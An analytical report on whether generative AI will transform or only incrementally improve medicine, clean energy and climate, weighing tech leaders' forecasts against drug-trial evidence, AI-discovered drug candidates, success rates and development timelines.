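# Can generative AI bring transformative gains in medicine, clean energy and climate, or only incremental ones?

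## What is being promised, and what would count as transformative?

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to produce new material, such as text, computer code, images or molecular designs. The best-known examples are large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google DeepMind's Gemini. The heads of all three companies say that AI will speed up medicine enormously, and their boldest predictions are that it will end most disease within about ten years. They have also promised cheap clean energy and a repaired climate. Drugmakers and many scientists and economists expect real but smaller and slower gains.

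### The promises

The ambition is older than today's generative AI. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and still runs DeepMind, told investors in 2010 that the company would solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else", according to McDowell's (2026) account of a talk at Stanford.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a biophysicist by training, has made the most detailed promise. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* introduced the much-repeated forecast that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He bases it on a rough argument. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, arguably drives more than half of all progress in biology. Few people make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, and often years later than they could have. Biologists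 knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent limits the rate of such discoveries, and that a large supply could raise it at least tenfold. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

The forecast's five to ten years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, a condition that quotations tend to omit. Amodei sums up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it might arrive as early as 2026. A tenfold rate means ten years of progress every year. In July 2026 Amodei told the health news site STAT that AI had not reached that point, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*.

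At the White House launch of a data-centre venture called Stargate on January 21, 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that "we will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate" and named cancer and heart disease, as Joshi (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Joint AI Venture With Oracle And SoftBank*. That spring, Google DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, said in CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. In Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he was asked for the best case if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and he spoke of "potentially curing maybe all diseases" ten or more years out. Definitions of AGI differ, but it roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

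Amodei returned to the subject several times in 2026. In an August post, he conceded that "AI will cure cancer" had become a cliché that most people think is deceptive. On September 23, as Anthropic announced a biological finding by Claude, he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In a November 10 video for investors considering Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Financial Express, *Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past*).

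The November sentence is a bigger claim than the essay's main forecast, because it is about what happens to patients when a disease becomes a relic, while a century of biological progress is about what scientists know and can do. The dates have also shifted a little. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 means before the end of 2036, so the period the essay describes would have to start by about 2031 if the work takes five years, and more or less immediately if it takes ten.

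Promises about energy and climate are vaguer. In a passage that Siegler quotes, Altman's September 2024 essay lists "fixing the climate" among the "astounding triumphs" to come, alongside a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. It adds that this will happen "incrementally", by which Altman seems to mean step by step, not by a small amount. Hassabis has been more specific about the means. In Perrigo's interview, he names fusion, better batteries and superconductors (materials that carry current without loss), and argues that with all three, energy would cost "basically zero". He also doubts that countries will act together quickly enough on climate, which leaves technology as the only way out. According to Fortune (2026), in early 2026 he was looking forward to a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, with new materials and fusion or solar power ending the energy crisis. Amodei's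 essay treats climate briefly, in its section on economic development, where he expects AI to improve technologies such as carbon removal and clean energy.

None of these statements gives the size of the emissions cuts, or a timeline more precise than a decade or so. The closest to a concrete commitment is an agreement between Google DeepMind and the British government, reported in December (Fortune, 2025). It covers materials science and clean energy, including fusion, and DeepMind said it would open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026.

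### Which AI?

Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, calls AI a "suitcase word", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for a word that people pack with whatever meaning they like. Manyika is a senior Google executive, so the complaint comes from inside the industry. In talk about cures, "AI" usually refers to three different things.

A specialised scientific model does one job. AlphaFold, for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. Hassabis and Manyika (2026) report in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* that DeepMind trained the system on about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over 30 to 40 years, then used it to predict about 200 million more. Hassabis looks for three features in a problem before trying this approach: a space of possible answers too large to search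 by brute force, enough data (or a good enough simulator) to learn the layout of that space, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding had all three, but many important problems do not.

A general-purpose model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a large language model that people use for many kinds of task, from drafting letters to reading genome data. An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out many steps with tools and little human direction. Agents today mostly run on general-purpose models, and many agents often work on the same task. For the finding Anthropic announced in September 2026, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching more than 200,000 enzyme sequences, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*.

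These distinctions matter because it is easy to credit one kind of AI system with another's success. Technology leaders usually cite AlphaFold when they argue that cures are near, yet the version that won the Nobel Prize is not generative in the everyday sense, because it predicts the shape a given protein takes. The work of the biochemist David Baker, who shared the prize, is closer to generative AI. His team adapted diffusion models, a technique also used in image generators, to start from random coordinates and remove the noise until they produce a new protein that fits a chosen site, such as a spot on a virus. In his essay, Amodei forecasts something different from both, a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments and invents methods, and he explicitly rejects the picture of AI as a tool for analysing data. He cites AlphaFold as a proof of principle from "a narrow tool in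 a narrow domain". So a success for a weather network or a protein model is evidence that AI helps science, but only weak evidence that a general-purpose model will cure anything. Likewise, a chatbot's medical mistakes are weak evidence about AI's ability to design molecules.

### Transformative and incremental

It makes sense to judge gains by their effect on final outcomes: deaths, emissions, the cost of energy and economic growth. A gain is transformative if it makes one of these change several times faster than before, and incremental if it is a real improvement but leaves the earlier trend roughly unchanged.

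Suppose the death rate from some cancer has been falling by 1.5 per cent a year. At that pace it halves in about 46 years. A new drug that increased the annual fall to 2 per cent would shorten the halving time to about 34 years, which would save many lives but still be incremental. An annual fall of 6 per cent would be transformative, because it would halve the death rate in about 11 years.

"Several times" is loose, so some cases will be arguable. A more serious drawback is that outcomes change last, so a discovery that will eventually transform medicine fails this test for years, as CRISPR would have in 1990. This is a reason to track how far a discovery has progressed as well as what it has changed, but not to call it transformative in advance.

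### How a drug reaches patients

In medicine, most of the work comes after the discovery. Researchers start with a target, usually a protein in the body, and look for a molecule that acts on it. Albert Bourla, the chief executive of Pfizer, gave an example from cancer on a panel at Davos in January 2025: AI may help find a promising target, but scientists still have to pair an antibody with that protein and arm it with a "warhead" that destroys the cancer cells and spares the healthy ones (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*). The candidate is then tested in cells and animals before it is tested in people. Phase I trials mainly check that it is safe, Phase II trials look for the first evidence that it works in patients, and Phase III trials try to confirm the effect in a much larger group, normally against a placebo or the existing treatment. A regulator,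 such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug. The whole process takes 10 to 15 years and costs an average of $2.5 billion per successful drug, and about 90 per cent of the candidates that enter human trials fail, according to The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026).

Hassabis told CBS News that it takes ten years and billions of dollars "to design just one drug", and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. Ten years is roughly the length of the whole development process, including trials, and design is the early part of it.

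### Five rungs of evidence

Claims about AI and science are easier to compare once it is clear how far each has got. There are five rungs.

1. A prediction, which nobody has yet tested. It can be a chief executive's forecast or a computer's output. In late 2025 researchers at the Swiss drugmaker Novartis used generative AI to design 15 million possible compounds against a protein involved in Huntington's disease. The Next Web reports that they made about 60 of them in the laboratory; the rest remain predictions.

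2. A laboratory result. Claude's agents picked out an unusual enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, with a layout that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic's scientists then confirmed at the bench that part of it produces short strands of RNA. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

3. A human trial or, in energy, a pilot plant. The company Insilico Medicine took an AI-discovered drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from the choice of target to Phase II in under 30 months. The Next Web puts the usual time at six to eight years.

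4. An approved or commercial product. Antiviral drugs such as sofosbuvir cure around 95 per cent of patients with hepatitis C, a figure that Amodei gives in Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*. His father died of the disease a few years before they appeared.

5. A change in population-level figures. Smallpox once killed people in enormous numbers, and since the late 1970s it has killed almost nobody.

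The hepatitis C drugs and the smallpox campaign came before generative AI, but they are on the list as examples of the upper rungs. The November promise about cancer and Alzheimer's is for something close to the smallpox case.

Some steps up the ladder are much harder than others. Moving from a prediction to a laboratory result can take a few weeks, as Amodei says it did for the enzyme system. Getting from there to an approved drug commonly takes a decade or more, and most candidates fail. Reports often blur even the difference between a prediction and a laboratory result. Manyika, who is enthusiastic about AI in science, acknowledges a record of simulated breakthroughs that did not match reality. The same ladder applies to energy. A new battery material might start as a database entry, then be made as a sample in a furnace, produced on a pilot line and sold, and perhaps eventually measurably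 reduce a country's emissions.

### The two positions

Those who expect transformation think that more intelligence, applied to every stage of research, will remove most of the delay. Amodei grants that experiments and institutions will limit AI at first, but expects it to find ways around them, for instance through laboratory models that better predict human responses. On this view, trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting their benefit takes a huge study. Drugs with large effects go faster, as when regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. On energy, Hassabis describes "root node" problems, such as fusion and materials design, whose solution would open new branches of research at once.

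Those who expect incremental gains accept that AI speeds up the early stages; The Next Web puts the saving in early discovery at 30 to 40 per cent. They point out that the failure rate in trials has not demonstrably improved. They argue that diseases such as Alzheimer's persist because nobody understands them well enough, and that searching through molecules faster does not supply that understanding. Dave Ricks, the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, said the November forecast would be amazing but is not likely, according to Kalinic in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*. These doubts rest on a validation bottleneck, meaning that people can test ideas in the physical world only so fast, however quickly a computer produces them. The same reasoning applies to energy, where people still have to build the plants.

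Amodei acknowledges the bottleneck. At Davos in 2025, he said the physical world and the limits of human institutions would hold AI back most, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025). He and the drugmakers disagree about how much time better ideas can save.

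## Has AI produced a cure, or even an approved drug?

No AI-discovered drug has cured a disease. By late November 2026, no regulator had approved one either, if "AI-discovered" means that software both picked the target and designed the molecule. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026), an anonymous website that keeps a tally on roughly those terms, showed zero cures and zero approvals on November 25.

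The answer depends on what counts as an AI-discovered drug, and there is no official definition. Neither the FDA nor ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of trials, records whether a company used AI to find a drug, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the life-sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs. Under a looser definition, the first approval came in September 2026, for a bile duct cancer drug, and a psoriasis pill may follow in March 2027.

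### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the drug that best fits the strict definition. About 5 million people worldwide have this lung-scarring disease, and half die within roughly two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not stop it.

Insilico first used AI to choose the target. Its scientists gave a program called PandaOmics data on gene and protein activity in scarred tissue, and maps of how proteins influence one another. The program also searched papers, patents and grant filings to see which genes and disease pathways other scientists were studying, and it favoured targets that seemed to matter in ageing. In one of the searches, the top-ranked candidate was TNIK, a kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off. This account comes from Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical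 Trial for Rentosertib* (2026).

The originality of the choice is debatable. Zuojun Xu, the lung specialist who leads the Phase III trial, says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. But TNIK works within several signalling pathways, such as TGF-β, that researchers already associated with scarring. The software seems to have made a new connection within known biology, which is useful but a smaller advance than discovering a new cause of the disease.

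Insilico's second use of AI was to design the molecule. It gave another program, Chemistry42, the three-dimensional structure of TNIK and had it propose compounds that would block the protein. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a review article, describes the method as a generative adversarial network combined with reinforcement learning. In such a network, one model proposes molecules and a second tries to tell them from real ones, so the first learns to make realistic proposals. Reinforcement learning then rewards proposals with good predicted qualities, such as strong action on the target and a low risk of side effects. Chemists made and tested nearly 80 of the compounds and chose one, according to Mint's *This biotech used AI to make a new pain drug*.

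All this took about 18 months. Insilico says that the 22 candidates it nominated between 2021 and 2024 each took 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. That comparison is the company's own, but nobody seriously disputes that the early stage has become faster.

The evidence that rentosertib helps patients comes from a Phase IIa trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Doctors at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to take a placebo or rentosertib at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups.

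The doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which falls as the lungs scar. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

This is a promising result. Existing drugs only slow the loss of lung capacity, so any gain is unusual. Insilico also reports that the benefit grew with the dose, which makes a fluke less likely. But each group had only about 18 patients, so three or four people who did unusually well or badly could shift the average by tens of millilitres. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that takes years to kill. Patients might gain a little at first and then decline as fast as before.

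The Phase III trial should settle this. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the first patient took the drug on September 9, 2026, at a hospital in Beijing. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and give each rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. That is more than four times as many patients as in the earlier trial, treated for more than four times as long. The main question is whether the drug slows the yearly decline in lung capacity. The most important secondary measure is how long patients go before the disease gets worse.

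Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial, if everything goes well. Three years looks too short, because the estimated date for the trial to finish collecting its main data is October 30, 2029, according to the registry entry reported in Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster*, an article on an investment site. The company would then have to analyse the results and regulators would have to review them, so approval before 2030 is unlikely. Since every trial centre is in China, regulators elsewhere may also want more evidence. At current survival rates, around half of the people diagnosed with the disease in the month the trial began will have died by 2030.

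Insilico's co-chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, recently volunteered for an early study of the company's new pain pill at a hospital in Abu Dhabi. Staff gave him electric shocks, put a chilli patch on his skin and drew his blood 32 times in less than a week. When Mint asked him about the hope that AI will speed up human trials, he answered, "In reality, no freaking way."

If rentosertib succeeds, it will be the first approved drug for which AI supplied both the target and the molecule, but it will probably not be a cure. The trial is designed to detect a slower decline, and a drug could pass that test while most patients kept getting worse.

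### What counts as an AI drug

The drug closest to an FDA decision is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it and sold it to the drugmaker Takeda for $4 billion. The evidence for it is far stronger than for rentosertib. Two Phase III trials, with about 1,800 patients in total, compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. After 16 weeks, about 70 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, against about 31 per cent on apremilast and 12 per cent on the placebo, according to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026). In a separate trial against Sotyktu, a newer pill from Bristol Myers Squibb, more than 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu.

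Takeda says the FDA has accepted its application for priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the decision in mid-March.

If the FDA approves zasocitinib, headlines will probably call it the first AI-designed drug. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* already describes it as AI-designed. The people who made it are less keen on the label. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, says that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound that the company identified in 2020 (AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, 2026). Ramy Farid, chief executive of Schrödinger, whose software Nimbus used, says that people did not hear about the drug as an AI success "because we weren't calling it AI" (Hindustan Times' *Biology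 Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*).

Their reluctance makes sense given how Nimbus found the molecule. Schrödinger's software simulates the physics of how a molecule interacts with a protein to estimate how tightly the two will bind. These simulations are slow, so chemists often train a machine-learning model on some of the results and use it to estimate the rest. Nimbus used physics and machine learning together to assess more than 13,000 compounds. But the target, a protein called TYK2 that relays immune signals, was already well known, and Sotyktu acts on the same one. The computers contributed a better molecule for a target that people had chosen. That is a real achievement, but the molecule is not a product of generative AI in the sense that rentosertib is.

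The cancer drug lirafugratinib is a similar case. The FDA (2026) approved it on September 23 for adults with previously treated advanced bile duct cancer whose tumours carry certain changes in the FGFR2 gene. Earlier drugs against the FGFR2 protein also block its close relatives, which causes side effects such as diarrhoea and often forces doctors to lower the dose, according to *Discovery of lirafugratinib (RLY-4008), a highly selective irreversible small-molecule inhibitor of FGFR2*. Relay Therapeutics, which discovered lirafugratinib, simulated how the proteins move to find a way to block FGFR2 alone.

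Relay calls the drug the first approved medicine from Dynamo, its system for combining computation with laboratory experiments, and told investors that Dynamo's machine-learning models learn from each round of design. Heffernan reports both statements, but neither shows how much machine learning contributed to this molecule. It is therefore fair to say either that the first AI drug has been approved or that it hasn't, as long as the claim includes a definition of "AI drug".

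The drug is also far from a cure. Tumours shrank in 46 per cent of patients, and the response typically lasted 11.8 months, according to Elevar Therapeutics (2026), which sells the drug. The trial had 116 patients and no comparison group. About 8,000 Americans are diagnosed with bile duct cancer each year, and the drug is suitable only for the minority with a particular genetic change.

A third drug in this middle group is GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from Generate Biomedicines. The company says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly to its target, a protein called TSLP, and last longer in the body, so that patients would need an injection only every six months. Two Phase III trials, each planned to enroll 786 patients, should produce results in late 2028 or early 2029. Generate registered the first as starting in December 2025, nine months before rentosertib's first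 Phase III dose.

Moderna and Merck's personalised cancer vaccine, intismeran autogene, is a borderline case of a different kind. The companies make a different version for each patient. Moderna sequences the patient's tumour, and an algorithm selects the mutations that the immune system seems most likely to recognise. The vaccine carries instructions for making protein fragments with those mutations, which teaches the immune system to attack cells that have them. Software helps to design every dose, but AI discovered neither the disease mechanism nor the idea of the vaccine. sagelyhealth (2026) reported in *New in Oncology* that melanoma patients who took the vaccine after surgery, along with the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab, still had fewer relapses five years later.

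The right definition depends on the question. If the question is whether computers help drugmakers, all of these count, and the answer is plainly yes. But drugmakers were using computers to design molecules long before ChatGPT, so by that definition much of the modern pharmaceutical industry qualifies. The promises that AI will end most disease are about systems that work out what causes a disease and how to treat it. Rentosertib is the only late-stage drug here that comes close to testing that idea, because it is the only one for which software proposed the target.

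All of these drugs are old by the standards of AI. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Insilico had its molecule by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The lack of approvals therefore mostly reflects the tools of five or more years ago, though sceptics sometimes use it to judge current AI. Long development times are also a problem for the optimists. Zasocitinib will have taken about seven years from compound to decision, and it did well at every stage. A drug designed today that went equally smoothly would reach the market around 2033 or 2034. That leaves time for roughly one generation of new drugs before the end of 2036, when Amodei's "less than a decade" runs out. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis runs to turn AlphaFold into medicines, had still not given a drug to a patient in November 2026, despite a reported value of $50 billion.

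### The failures

Most drugs that enter human trials fail, whether or not AI designed them, so a list of failed AI-designed drugs proves little on its own. The reasons they failed are more informative.

DSP-1181 is usually described as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020. The British company Exscientia and Japan's Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma developed it for obsessive-compulsive disorder and said that the exploratory research took less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. They dropped it after Phase I, although it appeared to be safe, so the faster research did not lead to a treatment. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that such decisions often depend on business strategy and competition as well as on the drug itself.

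BenevolentAI's lead drug, BEN-2293, was an ointment for eczema. In a trial of 91 adults over 28 days it was safe, but it did not reduce itching or inflammation enough to meet the trial's goals. After the results came out in April 2023, the company cut 180 jobs. The problem seems to have been the idea behind the drug rather than the molecule itself.

The most useful comparison for rentosertib is REC-994, which the American company Recursion tested for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. In the first Phase II results, 50 per cent of patients on the high dose had smaller lesions, against 28 per cent on the placebo. With longer follow-up, Recursion could not distinguish the patients' results from the natural course of the disease, and it ended the programme in May 2025. Rentosertib's 98.4 mL result is also a promising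 secondary measure from a small trial, and it too could disappear with longer follow-up.

Companies have stopped developing other candidates for various reasons. Verge Genomics tested a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and found that a marker of nerve damage rose instead of falling. Schrödinger abandoned a leukaemia drug after concluding that it had contributed to two patients' deaths.

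### The success rate

Finding out whether AI drugs do better than others requires counting all of them, including those that never made the news. In the best-known count, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) examined the pipelines of more than 100 companies that had used AI from the start and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. Between 80 and 90 per cent of those that finished Phase I succeeded, well above the industry's historical average, but in Phase II the success rate was only about 40 per cent.

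Those percentages come from small samples. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports 21 successes out of 24 drugs in Phase I and 4 out of 10 in Phase II.

If these 10 drugs are a random sample of AI drugs, then with 4 successes, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true Phase II success rate runs from about 12 to about 74 per cent. The industry average is about 29 per cent, so the data are consistent with AI drugs doing anywhere from less than half as well as ordinary ones to more than twice as well. If AI made no difference and each drug had a 29 per cent chance, a group of 10 would produce 4 or more successes about one time in three.

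The evidence from Phase I is stronger. The same calculation for 21 out of 24 gives an interval of roughly 68 to 97 per cent, which lies entirely above the industry average of about 52 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. IQVIA (2026), a research company that serves the drug industry, similarly reports that 75 per cent of programmes that used AI at small biotech companies passed Phase I over the past three years.

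It is less clear that AI deserves the credit. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues have pointed out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology with familiar kinds of chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. That cautious choice of projects could produce a high Phase I success rate on its own. There are also problems with the data. Much of it comes from the companies' own announcements, and "AI-discovered" covers everything from a drug designed entirely by AI to one where AI helped with a single step, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns.

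Newer counts are larger, but their Phase II success rates differ. An analysis in the journal *Cancer Treatment Reviews* found 129 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials by March 1, 2026, more than half of them for cancer. Five had reached Phase III. Heffernan gives success rates of 77.8 per cent in Phase I and 19.5 per cent in Phase II. The consultancy Oliver Wyman gives a much higher Phase II rate of 45 per cent, which PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* repeats. But that rate covers only 46 programmes, about half of which were still running.

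The table compares the two counts that cover both phases with the industry average. The last column is the product of the two rates, which is the share of drugs entering human trials that would reach Phase III.

| Count | Phase I success | Phase II success | Through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues, 75 drugs | 21 of 24 | 4 of 10 | 35% |
| *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, 129 drugs | 77.8% | 19.5% | 15% |
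| Industry average | 52% | 29% | 15% |

PitchBook, a financial data company, suggested in December 2025 that AI could raise the chance that a drug entering human trials is eventually approved from about 8 per cent to 18 per cent, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Multiplying the success rates in the top row of the table gives almost exactly the same result if AI drugs do as well as any others from Phase III onwards, so the prediction depends heavily on 4 drugs out of 10.

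If the middle row is right, AI drugs pass Phase I more often but fail Phase II more often, so they reach Phase III at the same rate as other drugs. But its Phase II rate of 19.5 per cent is probably too low. The smallest group that can give that percentage is 41 drugs, of which 8 passed. In an analysis for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), only 8 of 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies had completed Phase II by July 2025, while 60 had completed Phase I. More than 30 others can hardly have finished Phase II in the following eight months, so the 41 or more probably include drugs still in trials, which are counted as failures. Mint's description of the rates, as shares of the drugs that "entered each stage", also supports this.

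The true figure could therefore be anywhere from no improvement to more than double the usual chance of reaching Phase III. Even *Nature Medicine*'s 2025 report on rentosertib, whose own results gave the most reason for optimism, stated that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others.

Narrowing the range will take a while. If the real Phase II success rate is 40 per cent for AI drugs and 29 per cent for the industry, researchers would need about 140 completed Phase II programmes to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and the ASCO count included eight.

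## Is designing the molecule what holds cures back?

Most heads of drug companies say no. Drugs usually fail because they do not help patients enough, and a better-designed molecule helps little if the biological idea behind it is wrong. Human trials also take up more than half of a drug's development time, and faster design does not shorten them. Optimists accept much of this but reply that AI will also improve how targets are chosen and how trials are run.

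### Keys and locks

Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded the drug developer Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. As Hindustan Times puts the argument, AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials already fit their targets, and those targets are the wrong ones. Koller's company searches for new targets, so she stands to benefit from this view, but the evidence largely supports it.

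Insitro lays out that evidence in Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to one of Koller's essays. One study followed 640 drugs that entered pivotal trials, the large trials regulators rely on, between 1998 and 2008. Slightly more than half failed. Of the failures, 57 per cent did not work well enough, 17 per cent were unsafe, and 22 per cent were dropped for commercial or funding reasons.

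A drug can fail to work even when its target is right, because it doesn't reach the diseased tissue at a dose patients can tolerate, or because the trial is too small or enrols the wrong people. So 57 per cent probably overstates the share of wrong targets, and there is no good estimate of the true figure. The best clue comes from AstraZeneca, which began to demand stronger evidence on targets, on whether the drug reached them and on which patients to enrol. The share of its candidates that made it through Phase III rose from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016. The company said the main remaining cause of failure after that was an incorrect scientific hypothesis.

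Companies also concentrate on targets they already trust. Bruce Booth of the investment firm Atlas Venture counts more than 100 drug programmes against each of the eight most popular targets, and he expects AI to increase this concentration. The consultancy L.E.K. found that about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved 37 targets. Only about 30 new targets entered development that year, down from around 100 a year before the pandemic. Another drug for a familiar target may be better than the last, as zasocitinib seems to be, but it rarely helps people whose disease has no good target.

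Still, better design could prevent some failures. Alex Devereson, who works on AI in drug development at the consultancy McKinsey, says in a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint that about a quarter of mid-stage and late-stage failures come from safety problems caused by "off-target" effects, in which a drug acts on something other than its intended target. Current models struggle to predict these effects. Devereson complains that investors put their money into "the problems that are easiest to solve".

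### Isomorphic Labs and the Vertex test

The biggest bet on molecule design is Isomorphic Labs, which raised $5 billion in November 2026 at a reported valuation of $50 billion. At that valuation it is worth more than Biogen, a drugmaker with billions of dollars in annual sales.

On the hardest cases in one test of how well small molecules fit into proteins, Isomorphic Labs' design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, according to Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to 'solve all disease'*. On a test with antibodies, it scored about 76 per cent against AlphaFold 3's 48 per cent. But these tests measure only how well a molecule fits its target. Eli Lilly's Dave Ricks estimates that predicting a protein's structure is "one maybe 1,000th" of the problems in drug discovery (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*).

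Hassabis said in January 2026 that Isomorphic's first human trials would begin by the end of the year. In November he no longer gave a date, but said that regulatory submissions were on track and that there would be more to announce in 2027, according to NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*. The company seems to share some of Koller's concern, as it plans to spend part of the new funding on understanding how diseases work and on building its own clinical operation (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

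Vertex Pharmaceuticals had roughly 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds, and its executive chairman, Jeff Leiden, says none of them came up with a working drug. The result is hard to interpret. Leiden gave no dates, so some of the companies may have used tools that are now obsolete, and he did not say how often Vertex's own chemists succeed with the same data. He still considers AI useful as a scientist's "copilot", but he objects to companies that say it can do the job alone.

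### How much time faster design saves

In Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), Hassabis hoped that AI would speed up drug discovery that much. A drug takes about 12 years to develop on average. Assuming five of those years come before human trials, making that part ten times faster would shorten it to six months and the whole process to 7.5 years. If AI made that part instantaneous, the process would still take 7 years.

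This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer brings diminishing returns. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes this many times faster:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is 5/12. A tenfold speed-up (s = 10) makes the whole process 1.6 times faster, and an infinite speed-up makes it about 1.7 times faster.

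The gain from speeding up early work on a drug depends on how long trials take. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, found that drugs take 10.5 years on average to get from Phase I to approval. If the work before trials takes five years, making it ten times faster cuts the total from 15.5 years to 11, which is only 1.4 times faster.

The speed-ups that companies report are real but mostly smaller than tenfold. Novartis says that the average time from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate has fallen from three years to 18 to 24 months, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*. That saves 12 to 18 months, or around a tenth of a 12-year process. Novo Nordisk says it now needs about three rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule instead of eight, and that each round takes four weeks instead of eight, which would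 shrink 64 weeks of work to about 12. Waqas Haque, an oncologist who helped to compile the count of 129 AI-enabled drugs, expects many more of them to enter trials in the next few years but doesn't think regulators will approve them any sooner.

### How much the odds can improve

From 2011 to 2020, about 52 per cent of drugs passed Phase I, 29 per cent passed Phase II and 58 per cent passed Phase III, and regulators approved 91 per cent of those submitted. Multiplying these rates gives about 8 per cent, which matches BIO's figure of 7.9 per cent for drugs going from Phase I to approval.

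The table shows the effect of changing one rate at a time. The 87 per cent in the second row is the Phase I rate for AI-discovered drugs in the count by Jayatunga and colleagues.

| Scenario | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Review | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 52% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 8% |
| Phase I as good as for AI drugs | 87% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 13% |
| Every drug passes Phase I | 100% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 15% |
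| Every drug passes Phase II | 52% | 100% | 58% | 91% | 27% |

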